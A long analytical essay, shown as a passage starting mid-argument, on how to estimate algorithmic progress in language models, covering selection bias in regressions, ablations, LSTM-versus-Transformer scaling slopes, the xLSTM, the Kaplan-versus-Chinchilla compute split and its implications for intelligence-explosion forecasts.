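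If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, their models have low losses for both reasons, but the regression includes only the amount of data. It therefore overestimates β, the benefit of more data, and underestimates progress, which depends on b/β. If laboratories with excellent algorithms instead collect less data because they can beat their rivals without it, the regression underestimates β and overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes in Ho and colleagues' data. When the true rate of progress was 45 per cent a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and algorithmic quality produced an estimate of 16.5 per cent, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93 per cent. The exact figures depend on how much Whitfill assumed laboratories differ.

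To judge how large the bias might be, Whitfill compared Ho and colleagues' estimate of β, about 0.04, with the value of about 0.37 found in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed. If selection explains the whole difference, Ho and colleagues overstated the growth rate about ninefold. Over nine years, that correction would shrink the total gain from 22,000-fold to about threefold.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the correction is probably far too large. The experimental value comes from a formula with a floor, and leaving out the floor lowers the fitted exponent, as it did for the Chinchilla data. It also lowers the yearly rate b by about the same proportion, so b/β hardly changes. Ho and colleagues tried adding a floor and got similar exponents, but their fit put the floor near zero, so this was a weak test. They attribute the low exponent mainly to the range of model sizes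 in their data.

Whitfill's general objection still holds despite this problem, and it applies to the exponents as well as to the rate of progress. If better laboratories tend to train larger models, the fitted curve will be too steep even when every laboratory's own curve has the same slope. If this tendency strengthened over time, the exponent would appear to rise. Whitfill recommends experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms, or a search for historical events that changed laboratories' compute without affecting the quality of their algorithms.

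### Epoch's range of 1.1 to 300 times a year

In 2026 Epoch AI surveyed estimates of software progress, which includes improvements in training data as well as algorithms. With their margins of error, the estimates for pre-training range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The survey's author, who also worked on the 22,000-fold estimate, calls Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The survey gives the result of the 22,000-fold study as threefold a year, with a new interval of 1.5 to 64. The author's best guess for all training, not just pre-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

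Central estimates agree more closely than these ranges suggest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three sources that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months: Ho and colleagues' estimate, a guess by Dario Amodei, and price data. The agreement makes a several-fold yearly gain more credible, but it is little evidence about slopes because each source gives a single rate for all amounts of compute.

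The survey also covers whether known inventions could account for such speed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of ten times a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Its architecture doesn't look different enough to explain that. Epoch suggests that the gap comes partly from better data and partly from methods that work better at scale. The regressions mostly assume that a method's benefit doesn't grow with scale, and the fixed-score comparisons rarely have enough good data to test this.

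Methods applied after pre-training would increase the total, since Ho and colleagues deliberately left them out. The post-training techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied in 2023 usually gave 5- to 30-fold gains each. These figures are not yearly rates, and the gains may not multiply when a developer combines several techniques.

### Removing one component at a time

An ablation experiment avoids the problem of comparing different laboratories. Researchers train a model with and without one component, keep the other conditions the same, and calculate the compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes such a study on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. The study was meant to separate gains that depend on compute from gains that don't. It classified layer normalization, which keeps a network's internal values in a stable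 range, as a gain that doesn't depend on compute, because the method had helped much smaller networks in 2016 and developers still used it. That is good evidence that the method saves compute at both scales, but the saving could be larger at one scale than at the other.

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They chose a target loss of 5.3 because every version could reach it. At that loss, a model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about 0.5 per cent, so these are very weak language models.

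| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing values before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Replacing the SGD optimizer with AdamW | 1.67 |
| Encoding word positions as rotations instead of adding sine waves | 1.44 |
| Replacing the GeLU activation function with SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Using a simpler form of normalization, RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Changing how the learning rate falls during training | Less than 1.05 |

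The gains also overlap. Multiplied together, the individual estimates and the gain from replacing an LSTM with an early Transformer predict that the modern Transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM. The measured gain was 7.9-fold. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from refinements to the Transformer itself, which had a predicted combined gain of 3.55-fold but a measured gain of only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, and the modern engine would then look more valuable than it is. Similarly, removing one component from a modern Transformer can hurt performance more than that component's share of historical progress would suggest.

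The size of this overlap is uncertain. The gain of 1.33 comes from scaling curves fitted to many runs. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training runs instead, they got 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55, and the gain over the LSTM fell to 5.9. Either way, multiplying published gains is a poor way to estimate total progress.

Gundlach and colleagues also made generous allowances for improvements they didn't test. From the literature, they took gains of 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplied by the 7.9-fold gain from the improvements they did test, these give about 76-fold, or about 1/290 of the 22,000-fold estimate. At 10^16 FLOP, they put algorithmic progress at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's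 law would give in ten years.

However, the two totals apply to very different amounts of compute. The ablations describe models at the level of a Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, whereas most of the models in Ho and colleagues' data used hundreds to millions of times more compute. Either the 22,000 is much too high or some methods save far more in large runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues then compared LSTMs and Transformers across many sizes to decide between these explanations.

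### Progress compared with what?

If some gains grow with compute, the rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers. Each model uses more compute than the last, in line with the historical growth of about fourfold a year, but the method stays the same.

Compared with LSTMs, these models become about 63 per cent more efficient each year. Compared with dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, they need half as much compute at every size, so the rate of improvement is 0 per cent. After five years, the gain over an LSTM has grown more than elevenfold, while the gain over a dense Transformer is still twofold. Both figures are correct. An LSTM would fall further behind as runs got larger, but a developer already using dense Transformers would get only the initial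 halving of compute from the series.

The same effect could inflate the estimate from a regression like Ho and colleagues'. Suppose the Transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's and nobody invents anything after the Transformer. Its advantage over the LSTM would still grow as developers trained larger models. In a formula with fixed exponents, the time terms could count part of that growth as yearly algorithmic progress, and researchers could mistake the effect of a single invention in 2017 for a steady supply of small improvements.

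Forecasters who extend the trend face a different risk, which is that better algorithms may stop raising capability if compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts the usual assumption, that capability equals algorithmic quality A times training compute T, with an extreme alternative in which capability equals min(A, T)·T. In the alternative, better algorithms help only while A is below T, so if compute is fixed, capability cannot rise above T². The two formulas could fit the same history if compute had always grown fast enough for developers to use each new algorithm.

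Gundlach and colleagues trained models with no more than 29 million parameters and extrapolated from there, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* goes too far in saying they show conclusively that the usual formula is wrong. Still, developers clearly could not expect a 22,000-fold saving at every scale.

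## From LSTMs to Transformers

The Transformer replaced the LSTM as the standard design for language models soon after 2017. If much of the 22,000-fold gain depends on scale, the Transformer is its most likely source. It is also the most promising case for the slope criterion, because hardly anyone would call it a minor refinement.

### How the two designs use earlier text

An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads a text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-length list of numbers. Three sets of gates control this memory, with values between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at each token. The forget gate sets how much of each stored number to keep, the input gate how much new information to add, and the output gate how much of the memory to use for the next prediction. The network can use only the information about earlier tokens that the gates have let through.

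A Transformer keeps a separate record of every token in its context, which is the stretch of text it can use. Attention scores each earlier token for its relevance to the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the stored records using those weights. A feed-forward network then processes the result, and the model repeats both steps in each layer. Translation systems had used attention since 2014 alongside recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, dropped the recurrence and used only attention to carry information between tokens.

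The difference matters most when the useful information is a long way back. Suppose a news report names a witness in its opening sentence and again 800 tokens later. An LSTM can predict the name only if the name has survived 800 updates to a memory that also holds everything else, and the gates had to preserve it before anything in the text showed that it would matter again. A Transformer still has the original record, and a single attention step can retrieve it from any distance. Such links are also hard to learn with an LSTM, because during training a correction has to travel back through all 800 steps and tends to fade.

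Attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer, whereas an LSTM does the same amount of work for every token. But a Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, while a standard LSTM has to process them one at a time. This lets Transformers make much better use of modern chips. Scaling curves plot performance against the number of operations rather than hours of training, so they leave out this speed advantage, which was a large part of the Transformer's practical appeal.

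### Early evidence from text and speech

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same web text as their Transformers, with the same context of 1,024 tokens. At equal numbers of parameters, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the Transformers did but predicted later ones less well, which fits the difference in memory. Another result in the paper may explain why the gap could grow with scale. Loss falls roughly as a power law with a token's position in the context, and the exponent is larger for larger models, which suggests that they recognize patterns in earlier text more quickly. However, Kaplan and colleagues compared the two architectures by model size instead of compute, so the comparison doesn't show whether their scaling exponents for compute differ.

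*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) compared how LSTMs and Transformers improve with compute on speech. Droppo and Elibol used up to 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to train both to predict the next few moments of sound. With a shared loss floor of 0.306, they got compute exponents of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers. Halving the loss above the floor would take about 64 times more compute with an LSTM and 34 times more with a Transformer. The LSTMs did better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected the Transformers to overtake them as models grew.

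These exponents describe errors in predicting sound, so we can't compare their values with those for text. Their ratio is more informative, and the Transformer's exponent is 18 per cent higher. The same floor fitted both designs, which helps because a difference in floors could otherwise have looked like a difference in slope. But Droppo and Elibol give no margins of error for the slopes, and a gap of 0.03 is small enough for that to matter.

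### The scaling experiment on language

Gundlach and colleagues ran a more direct test for language models. They trained a plain one-layer LSTM, a modern Transformer and an old-style Transformer, which they made by removing the refinements from their ablations, except for the change of optimizer. They varied the width of each design from 32 to 256 units, so the Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 11.2 million. They trained the models on 128-token sequences of web text, with about 40 tokens per parameter. According to Epoch AI, the runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, but the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17.

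After subtracting a floor of 1.9 from every curve, Gundlach and colleagues got exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for the old-style Transformer. The modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4.

The exponents explain this increase. Reducing the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 lowers the part above the floor from 3.4 to 2.5. That takes about 98 times more compute with the LSTM's exponent of 0.067 and about 27 times more with the Transformer's 0.093, so the LSTM's compute disadvantage grows by a further factor of 3.6.

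Several years of refinements to the Transformer lowered its curve but barely changed the slope, as expected of ordinary engineering under the slope criterion. Even a small change in slope can matter over a wide range of compute, however. If the exponents were exactly 0.089 and 0.093, the modern Transformer's advantage over the old-style one would nearly double between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves fitted to these tiny models to the compute of each year's largest training runs. At 2017 compute, the Transformer's estimated gain over the LSTM is about 77-fold. At 2023 compute, which their trend line puts at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, it is 352-fold. The 2023 estimate assumes that developers still divided compute between model size and data by the rule used before 2022. Correcting that rule adds a further factor of 3.7, and gains that don't depend on scale bring the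 total to 3,360-fold.

Because the gains multiply, their shares of the total make sense only on a logarithmic scale, where the move from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for 72 per cent. If this is even roughly right, the fixed-percentage assumption led Ho and colleagues to an estimate of only 8.4-fold, which leaves out most of the Transformer's contribution.

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens and many small improvements that nobody tested could explain the difference. The 22,000 figure could also be too high, since its margin of error is wide.

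### How sensitive the extrapolation is

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave a total of 6,930-fold. The revised version, from a year later, gives sensitivity ranges for its estimates. Comparing the central figures shows why a single number would be misleading.

| Compute-equivalent gain | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern Transformer, at a loss of 5.3 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
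| LSTM to modern Transformer, at a loss of 4.4 | 26 | 29 |
| LSTM to Transformer, at 2017 compute | 91 | 77 |
| LSTM to Transformer with the old division of compute, at 2023 compute | 725 | 352 |
| All improvements, at 2023 compute | 6,930 | 3,360 |

In the revision, the gains for small models rose, but the gain at 2023 compute fell by half. A slight change in slope is enough to cause this. With exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for the Transformer, the Transformer's gain grows about 100-fold between 10^16 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.070, the gain would grow 46-fold, and if it were 0.064, about 240-fold. Estimates of the Transformer's exponent vary by much more than 0.003. Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with a study that found values from 0.092 to 0.106 using the same tokenizer and slightly different data.

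Epoch AI objects to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", and adds that the way gains depend on scale might itself change with scale. Even the 29-fold gain seems to require extrapolating beyond the LSTM runs. The first version put this gain at 26-fold, which Epoch AI places at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP for the Transformer. An LSTM would need nearly 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the same loss, about eight times the upper limit of the LSTM runs. According to the first version, the fits used only points from 10^16 FLOP upwards. The LSTM slope was therefore measured over about one order of magnitude, and the forecast for 2023 extends it by several more.

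Gundlach and colleagues cite an outside estimate for the middle of the range, by Sanderson and colleagues, of a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10^19 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' own curve would give more than 100-fold there. Both estimates are well above 7.9-fold, which supports a gain that grows with compute, but the lower one implies much slower growth.

### Was the LSTM a fair opponent?

Gundlach and colleagues had good reason to choose a one-layer LSTM. It beat a two-layer version at both the largest and the smallest sizes they tried, and it fits Droppo and Elibol's finding that LSTMs work best with one layer for every 256 units of width. But by that rule, an LSTM 2,560 units wide should have ten layers. Nobody would build a one-layer LSTM for a 10^22 FLOP run. If extra layers start to help just beyond the tested range, the best LSTM curve would fall below the extrapolated line, and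 the Transformer's gain would be smaller than 352-fold.

The training sequences were only 128 tokens long. If the Transformer's advantage comes from using long contexts, a test with longer texts might find a larger gap. However, according to the listed settings, LSTM training passed corrections back only 32 tokens at a time. This is a common way to train recurrent networks, but it makes links across longer distances harder to learn, so part of the measured gap might come from the training procedure.

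The models are also small enough to distort a scaling curve. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a network 32 units wide needs about 1.6 million parameters to store its vocabulary, which is nearly all the parameters in the smallest models. As the networks get wider, a larger share of their parameters is in the layers that differ between an LSTM and a Transformer. Some of the apparent difference in slope could come from this shift, which would matter much less in large models.

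Tuning is harder to judge. Gundlach and colleagues spent equal effort on all three designs, searching for good learning rates at several sizes and fitting a trend to set the rest. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and this lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The LSTM was still at a slight disadvantage, because researchers have published years of advice on scaling Transformers and very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that an extensive search at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. They cite SGD, an old training method that many researchers thought was inherently worse for Transformers until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with better settings.

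Transformers probably do have a steeper slope than LSTMs. Two groups found this in different kinds of data, each using the same floor for both designs, and the way attention works gives a reason to expect it. The size of the difference is much less certain. If the ratio of exponents were 1.18, as in speech, the gain would grow about 12-fold between 10^16 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, instead of 100-fold.

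### Recurrent networks after the LSTM

Gundlach and colleagues left out LSTM variants developed after 2018 because they wanted to measure what the Transformer had replaced. One of those variants, the xLSTM, raises a different problem for the slope criterion. It keeps the LSTM's gates and fixed-size memory but enlarges the memory from a list of numbers to a grid. It can process a training text in parallel, and its memory layers alternate with feed-forward networks, as attention layers do in a Transformer.

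*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared the xLSTM with Transformers built like Meta's Llama 2. Its 672 training runs covered models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and budgets from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, reaching the scale that Gundlach and colleagues could only extrapolate to. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every budget.

The two curves are nearly parallel. With about 22 tokens of data per parameter, the exponent was 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the Transformer. These fits have no floor, so we can't compare their exponents with 0.067 and 0.093. Leaving out the floor also makes a curve with lower loss look flatter, which could explain the xLSTM's slightly smaller exponent.

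If all recurrent networks had the slope disadvantage that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the LSTM, the Transformer's gain would have grown about 30-fold over the range of compute in this study. Instead, the Transformer never caught up. A language model with a fixed-size memory evidently needn't have a shallower scaling curve.

The xLSTM's lead comes largely from the amount of compute that attention requires. Beck and colleagues trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention uses a substantial part of a Transformer's compute budget. The xLSTM uses less compute to carry information between tokens, so the same budget can train a larger model. When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against model size, the best models of both designs fell close to a single line. Long contexts gave the Transformer its edge over the LSTM, but they are also where it needs the most compute.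 Tests at 2,048 and 16,384 tokens showed that the xLSTM's advantage grows with the length of the text.

The xLSTM's own developers, including LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, ran the study. It measures average loss and doesn't test tasks such as finding one detail in a long document, where a fixed-size memory might do worse. But Beck and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, in which other designs whose computation grows only in proportion to text length scaled about as well as Transformers.

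This doesn't change the historical comparison, since nobody had an xLSTM in 2017, but it makes it harder to say which idea steepened the curve. If a model without attention can match the Transformer's slope, attention may be one of several ways to get that slope. The cause might instead be something the two designs share, such as the deep stack of feed-forward layers between the memory steps. To find out, someone would have to train the old LSTM and the xLSTM over the same range of compute with the same floor, then swap their components one at a time. Until then, the Transformer is an example of a new design with a steeper curve, but we don't know which part of the design made it steeper.

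### Small developers and small trials

If the Transformer's gain does grow with compute, its value depends on how much compute a developer has. On the revised figures, replacing an LSTM with a modern Transformer cuts the compute needed to train a very small model about eightfold. At 10^22 FLOP, even an old-style Transformer with a good division of compute cuts it more than a thousandfold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new architectures help developers with the largest budgets most, and so could widen the gap between large and small companies. This applies to developers who train models from scratch. Those who adapt a larger company's released model get some of the benefit without paying for the large training run.

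Gundlach and colleagues also warn that transformative methods could look modest in small experiments, or even make small models worse. In the speech results, for example, a laboratory that could train only small networks would have kept its LSTMs. The warning is weaker for language, where the old-style Transformer already cut compute about sixfold at the smallest scale they tested, far more than any single refinement in their ablations. The Transformer looked like a major advance long before anyone could have seen a thousandfold gain, so it is little evidence of how many methods with better slopes researchers have discarded after disappointing trials.

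Researchers can reduce this risk by comparing slopes instead of single scores. Gundlach and colleagues found a difference in slope with models of under 30 million parameters, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a commercial model. The sensitivity of their forecast shows the limits of this approach. A series of cheap runs might justify a larger trial, but researchers can't use it to predict with much confidence whether the gain at full scale will be 50-fold or 500-fold.

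### Could AI systems accelerate AI research without more compute?

The dependence on compute also matters for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and find better algorithms, which produce better AI researchers, and the cycle speeds up even with a fixed supply of chips. Past algorithmic progress is one of the main pieces of evidence about whether this could happen. If much of that progress came from using the same methods in ever larger runs, it is weaker evidence of what research could achieve without more chips.

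Forethought estimated the difference from the first version's figures. From 2017 to 2025, algorithmic gains were 21,400-fold along the historical path of growing compute, with efficiency doubling about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gains would have been 155-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain would still have come from the single switch to the Transformer. Without another invention of that size, progress at constant compute would have been much slower than a 13-month doubling time suggests.

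Epoch AI also describes an error in the opposite direction. Models of a software intelligence explosion depend on the returns to research, which relate growth in research effort to growth in software efficiency. Progress accelerates if the returns are above 1 and slows if they are below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, but some assume that software improves only threefold a year. Epoch AI thinks this rate is too low, and a higher one would raise the estimated returns. It considers the net effect unclear. It also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data, so at least some progress doesn't need larger training runs.

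An intelligence explosion at fixed compute could still start with a large amount of it. If it began at 10^27 FLOP, it could use any method that works well at that scale, including methods whose gains would not have shown up in the small runs of 2017. Forethought argues that larger compute budgets open up new groups of algorithms, so past progress at constant compute may be a poor guide to what automated researchers would find. A method that gives a 3-fold gain today might give a 100-fold gain if discovered later, when training runs were larger. This would allow a large jump at constant compute, although increasing that method's gain further would still require more chips.

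*AI 2040* is a proposal to let training runs grow a millionfold, from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP, by 2035 while slowing algorithmic research. Forethought concludes that holding back algorithms during this growth might be much harder than the proposal assumes, because methods with better slopes are easier to notice in large runs.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses the same history to argue for a sudden takeoff, a very rapid rise to superhuman AI. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, amount to perhaps tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year. To Byrnes, this suggests that researchers get close to the limits of a new approach quickly. If a different kind of AI replaced language models, its developers would also make it efficient quickly, and people would have little warning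 before it became very capable.

Byrnes calls the comparison with language models fairly weak evidence, and it supports a sudden takeoff only with further assumptions. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need very little compute and no large collection of training data, so researchers could test ideas quickly. But most of the Transformer's estimated gain over the LSTM appears only in very large training runs. If the next approach also needed large runs to show its value, the supply of chips would limit how suddenly it could take off.

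## From Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's

Apart from the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, Gundlach and colleagues identified only one source of gains that grow with compute, and it didn't require a new model design. In 2022 developers learned that they had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. Correcting the ratio of text to model size saves more compute in larger runs, so on a graph it can look like a better method with a steeper curve. The field's best-known exponent also rose at this point, from about 0.05 to about 0.15, mostly because researchers had started fitting a different formula.

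### Two rules for spending a compute budget

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, and the best amount of text as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues put both powers near 0.5 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. We can call these powers split exponents to distinguish them from the exponent of the loss curve.

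With a thousand times as much compute, a developer following Kaplan's rule would make the model about 155 times as large and train it on 6.5 times as much text. Under Chinchilla's rule, both would grow about 32-fold.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the split in three ways. First, they traced the lowest loss any training curve reached at each amount of compute. Second, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and fitted a parabola to find the best size for each. Third, they fitted one formula for the loss to all the runs. The three methods gave split exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

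### Why the wrong rule costs more in larger runs

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of following Kaplan's rule from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A/N^α is the extra loss from too small a model, and B/D^β the extra loss from too little text. With the published values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the best split of compute C between parameters and tokens makes both terms fall as C^(−0.154).

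Under Kaplan's rule, the model-size term falls as C^(−0.248) (0.73 × 0.34 = 0.248), while the text term falls only as C^(−0.076). By 10^24 FLOP, the text term makes up about nine-tenths of the loss above the floor, yet most extra compute still goes into making the model bigger.

The table gives the compute multiplier from switching to the best split, calculated from Gundlach and colleagues' equation. It also gives the tokens per parameter under Kaplan's rule. For comparison, Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter.

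| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter under Kaplan's rule | Gain from the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 195 | 1.5 |
| 10^18 | 67 | 1.1 |
| 10^19 | 23 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 8 | 1.2 |
| 10^21 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| 10^24 | 0.1 | 18 |

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, the gain is 3.7-fold. This is the factor that enters their total of 3,360.

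The historical saving was probably smaller than that figure, which assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly. Gundlach and colleagues concede that nobody knows what recipe many of them used. At the compute budget of Gopher, the model that Chinchilla outperformed, the rule would have called for about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens. DeepMind used 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the same formula, a model that followed the rule would have used 14 times the necessary compute, while Gopher used about four times.

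Gundlach and colleagues describe the change as a scale-dependent gain rather than an exponent shift, because the curve under Kaplan's rule bends. Its slope above the floor falls from about 0.17 at 10^18 FLOP to 0.09 at 10^24 and approaches 0.076, while the slope under the best split stays at 0.154. Someone who compared the two rules only in very large runs would see two nearly straight lines, one much steeper than the other, and might well conclude that the steeper one came from a better architecture.

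In small runs the comparison goes the other way. Between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP, the gap between the rules narrows, so Kaplan's rule has the steeper curve. A researcher who chose between them by extending those slopes would have picked the wrong one. (This stretch of the calculation lies below the compute budgets that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, so the exact numbers are uncertain.)

Chinchilla's rule is a problem for the slope criterion. It was an important discovery that changed how companies spent a great deal of money, but the improvement came from better choices of model size and amount of training data. The model was still a Transformer trained to predict text. If that improvement counts as a fundamental insight because it made the curve steeper, the term "fundamental insight" loses most of its meaning.

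### Why the two groups got different rules

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between the two rules to the learning rate, a plausible explanation that turned out to be mostly wrong. The learning rate sets how large a correction the model makes at each training step, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models, so shorter runs ended before the rate had come down.

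Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected features of the setup one by one. They analysed more than 900 training runs, with models from 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table shows their results on one of two collections of web text; results on the other were similar.

| Setup | Split exponent for model size |
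|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
| Counting the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

When Kaplan and colleagues counted compute, they left out the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. That layer accounts for about 10 per cent of the compute in a large model, but about 90 per cent in the smallest ones.

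Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model, and some small models reached their best stopping point before it ended. They needed extra text to get past warmup, which made small models appear to need more data than they do. The batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each correction, was also too large for small models, leaving them only a few hundred steps of training.

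The starting value of 0.84 is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw result was 0.88, which they adjusted for batch size. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer but left the other two mistakes in place, they got 0.72.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a compatible answer almost entirely with algebra. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded embedding parameters, the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, when they counted model size. Pearce and Song removed those parameters from the Chinchilla formula and simulated models in Kaplan's size range. They got a split exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reproduced the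 discrepancy the same way with two-layer Transformers.

All these mistakes distort small runs more than large ones, so they change the slope of the fitted line, not just its position. The same happens to loss curves. Porian and colleagues found that shorter warmup and better tuning each lowered the loss of small models by up to 0.5 but barely helped large ones. A carelessly tuned series of models can therefore have a steeper loss curve than a well-tuned one. If researchers tune an old method thoroughly and a new one only at its largest size, the new method gets a better exponent even if it scales no better.

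Lowering the learning rate, by contrast, helped more as compute grew and seemed to make the loss fall faster. This is another case of a routine training choice affecting the slope.

### One range of data, two exponents

The groups also disagreed about the loss itself, because only the Chinchilla formula has a floor. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a post written two months after the Chinchilla paper, put both formulas in the same units. With c for the base-10 logarithm of compute in FLOP, they are:

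Kaplan: L = 26.387 / 10^(0.05c)

Chinchilla: L = 1.69 + 514.5 / 10^(0.156c) + 560.2 / 10^(0.1512c)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, Kaplan | Loss, Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.32 | 3.55 |
| 10^19 | 2.96 | 3.00 |
| 10^20 | 2.64 | 2.61 |
| 10^21 | 2.35 | 2.34 |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.91 |
| 10^26 | 1.32 | 1.80 |

Kaplan and colleagues' largest runs used roughly 10^21 FLOP, and the fixed budgets that Hoffmann and colleagues tested ran from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21. Between 10^19 and 10^21, where the two studies overlap, the predictions differ by less than 0.04, even though one exponent is three times the other. Some of that agreement is luck, because the groups used different text and tokenized it differently. The comparison still shows that a straight line and a curve can stay close for a few orders of magnitude and then separate.

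At 10^24 FLOP the two predicted losses differ by 0.25, which is a large gap in terms of compute. On Kaplan's curve, it would take only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, sixteen times less, to reach the loss that Chinchilla's formula predicts for 10^24.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their law for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than their law for data allowed. They calculated that the two laws would meet near 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, at a loss of about 1.7. They suggested that this loss might be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, but warned that the meeting point could be off by a factor of ten either way. Two years later, the Chinchilla fit estimated a floor of 1.69. The two values are close partly by coincidence, because the studies used different text, but Kaplan and colleagues were right that the straight line couldn't continue.

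Pearce and Song checked how much of the difference in exponents comes from the method of fitting. They generated artificial losses from the Chinchilla formula, whose exponent is 0.155 with one set of constants and 0.178 with another. They then fitted these losses as Kaplan and colleagues had, using small models, leaving out embedding parameters and assuming no floor. Although the formula was unchanged, the exponents dropped to 0.066 and 0.069, close to the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size. Pearce and Song also found that leaving out the embedding parameters makes the curve for small models look straighter, and they speculate that this is why Kaplan and colleagues saw no need for a floor.

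Porian and colleagues' own fit, with a floor and a tuned optimizer, gave an exponent of about 0.1. Careful studies of ordinary Transformers have thus reported exponents of 0.05, 0.1, 0.155 and 0.178. That range is wider than the gap between Gundlach and colleagues' exponents for the LSTM and the Transformer.

### Mistakes in the Chinchilla fit

Chinchilla's formula had problems too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the published formula didn't fit 240 of the original data points, which they reconstructed from a published chart. They read each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour.

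One reason was rounding. The paper gave the data exponent β as 0.28, but notes in its source files had 0.2849. For a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens, the rounding increases the text term by about 13 per cent. The other, more serious reason was that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program averaged the errors over data points instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit.

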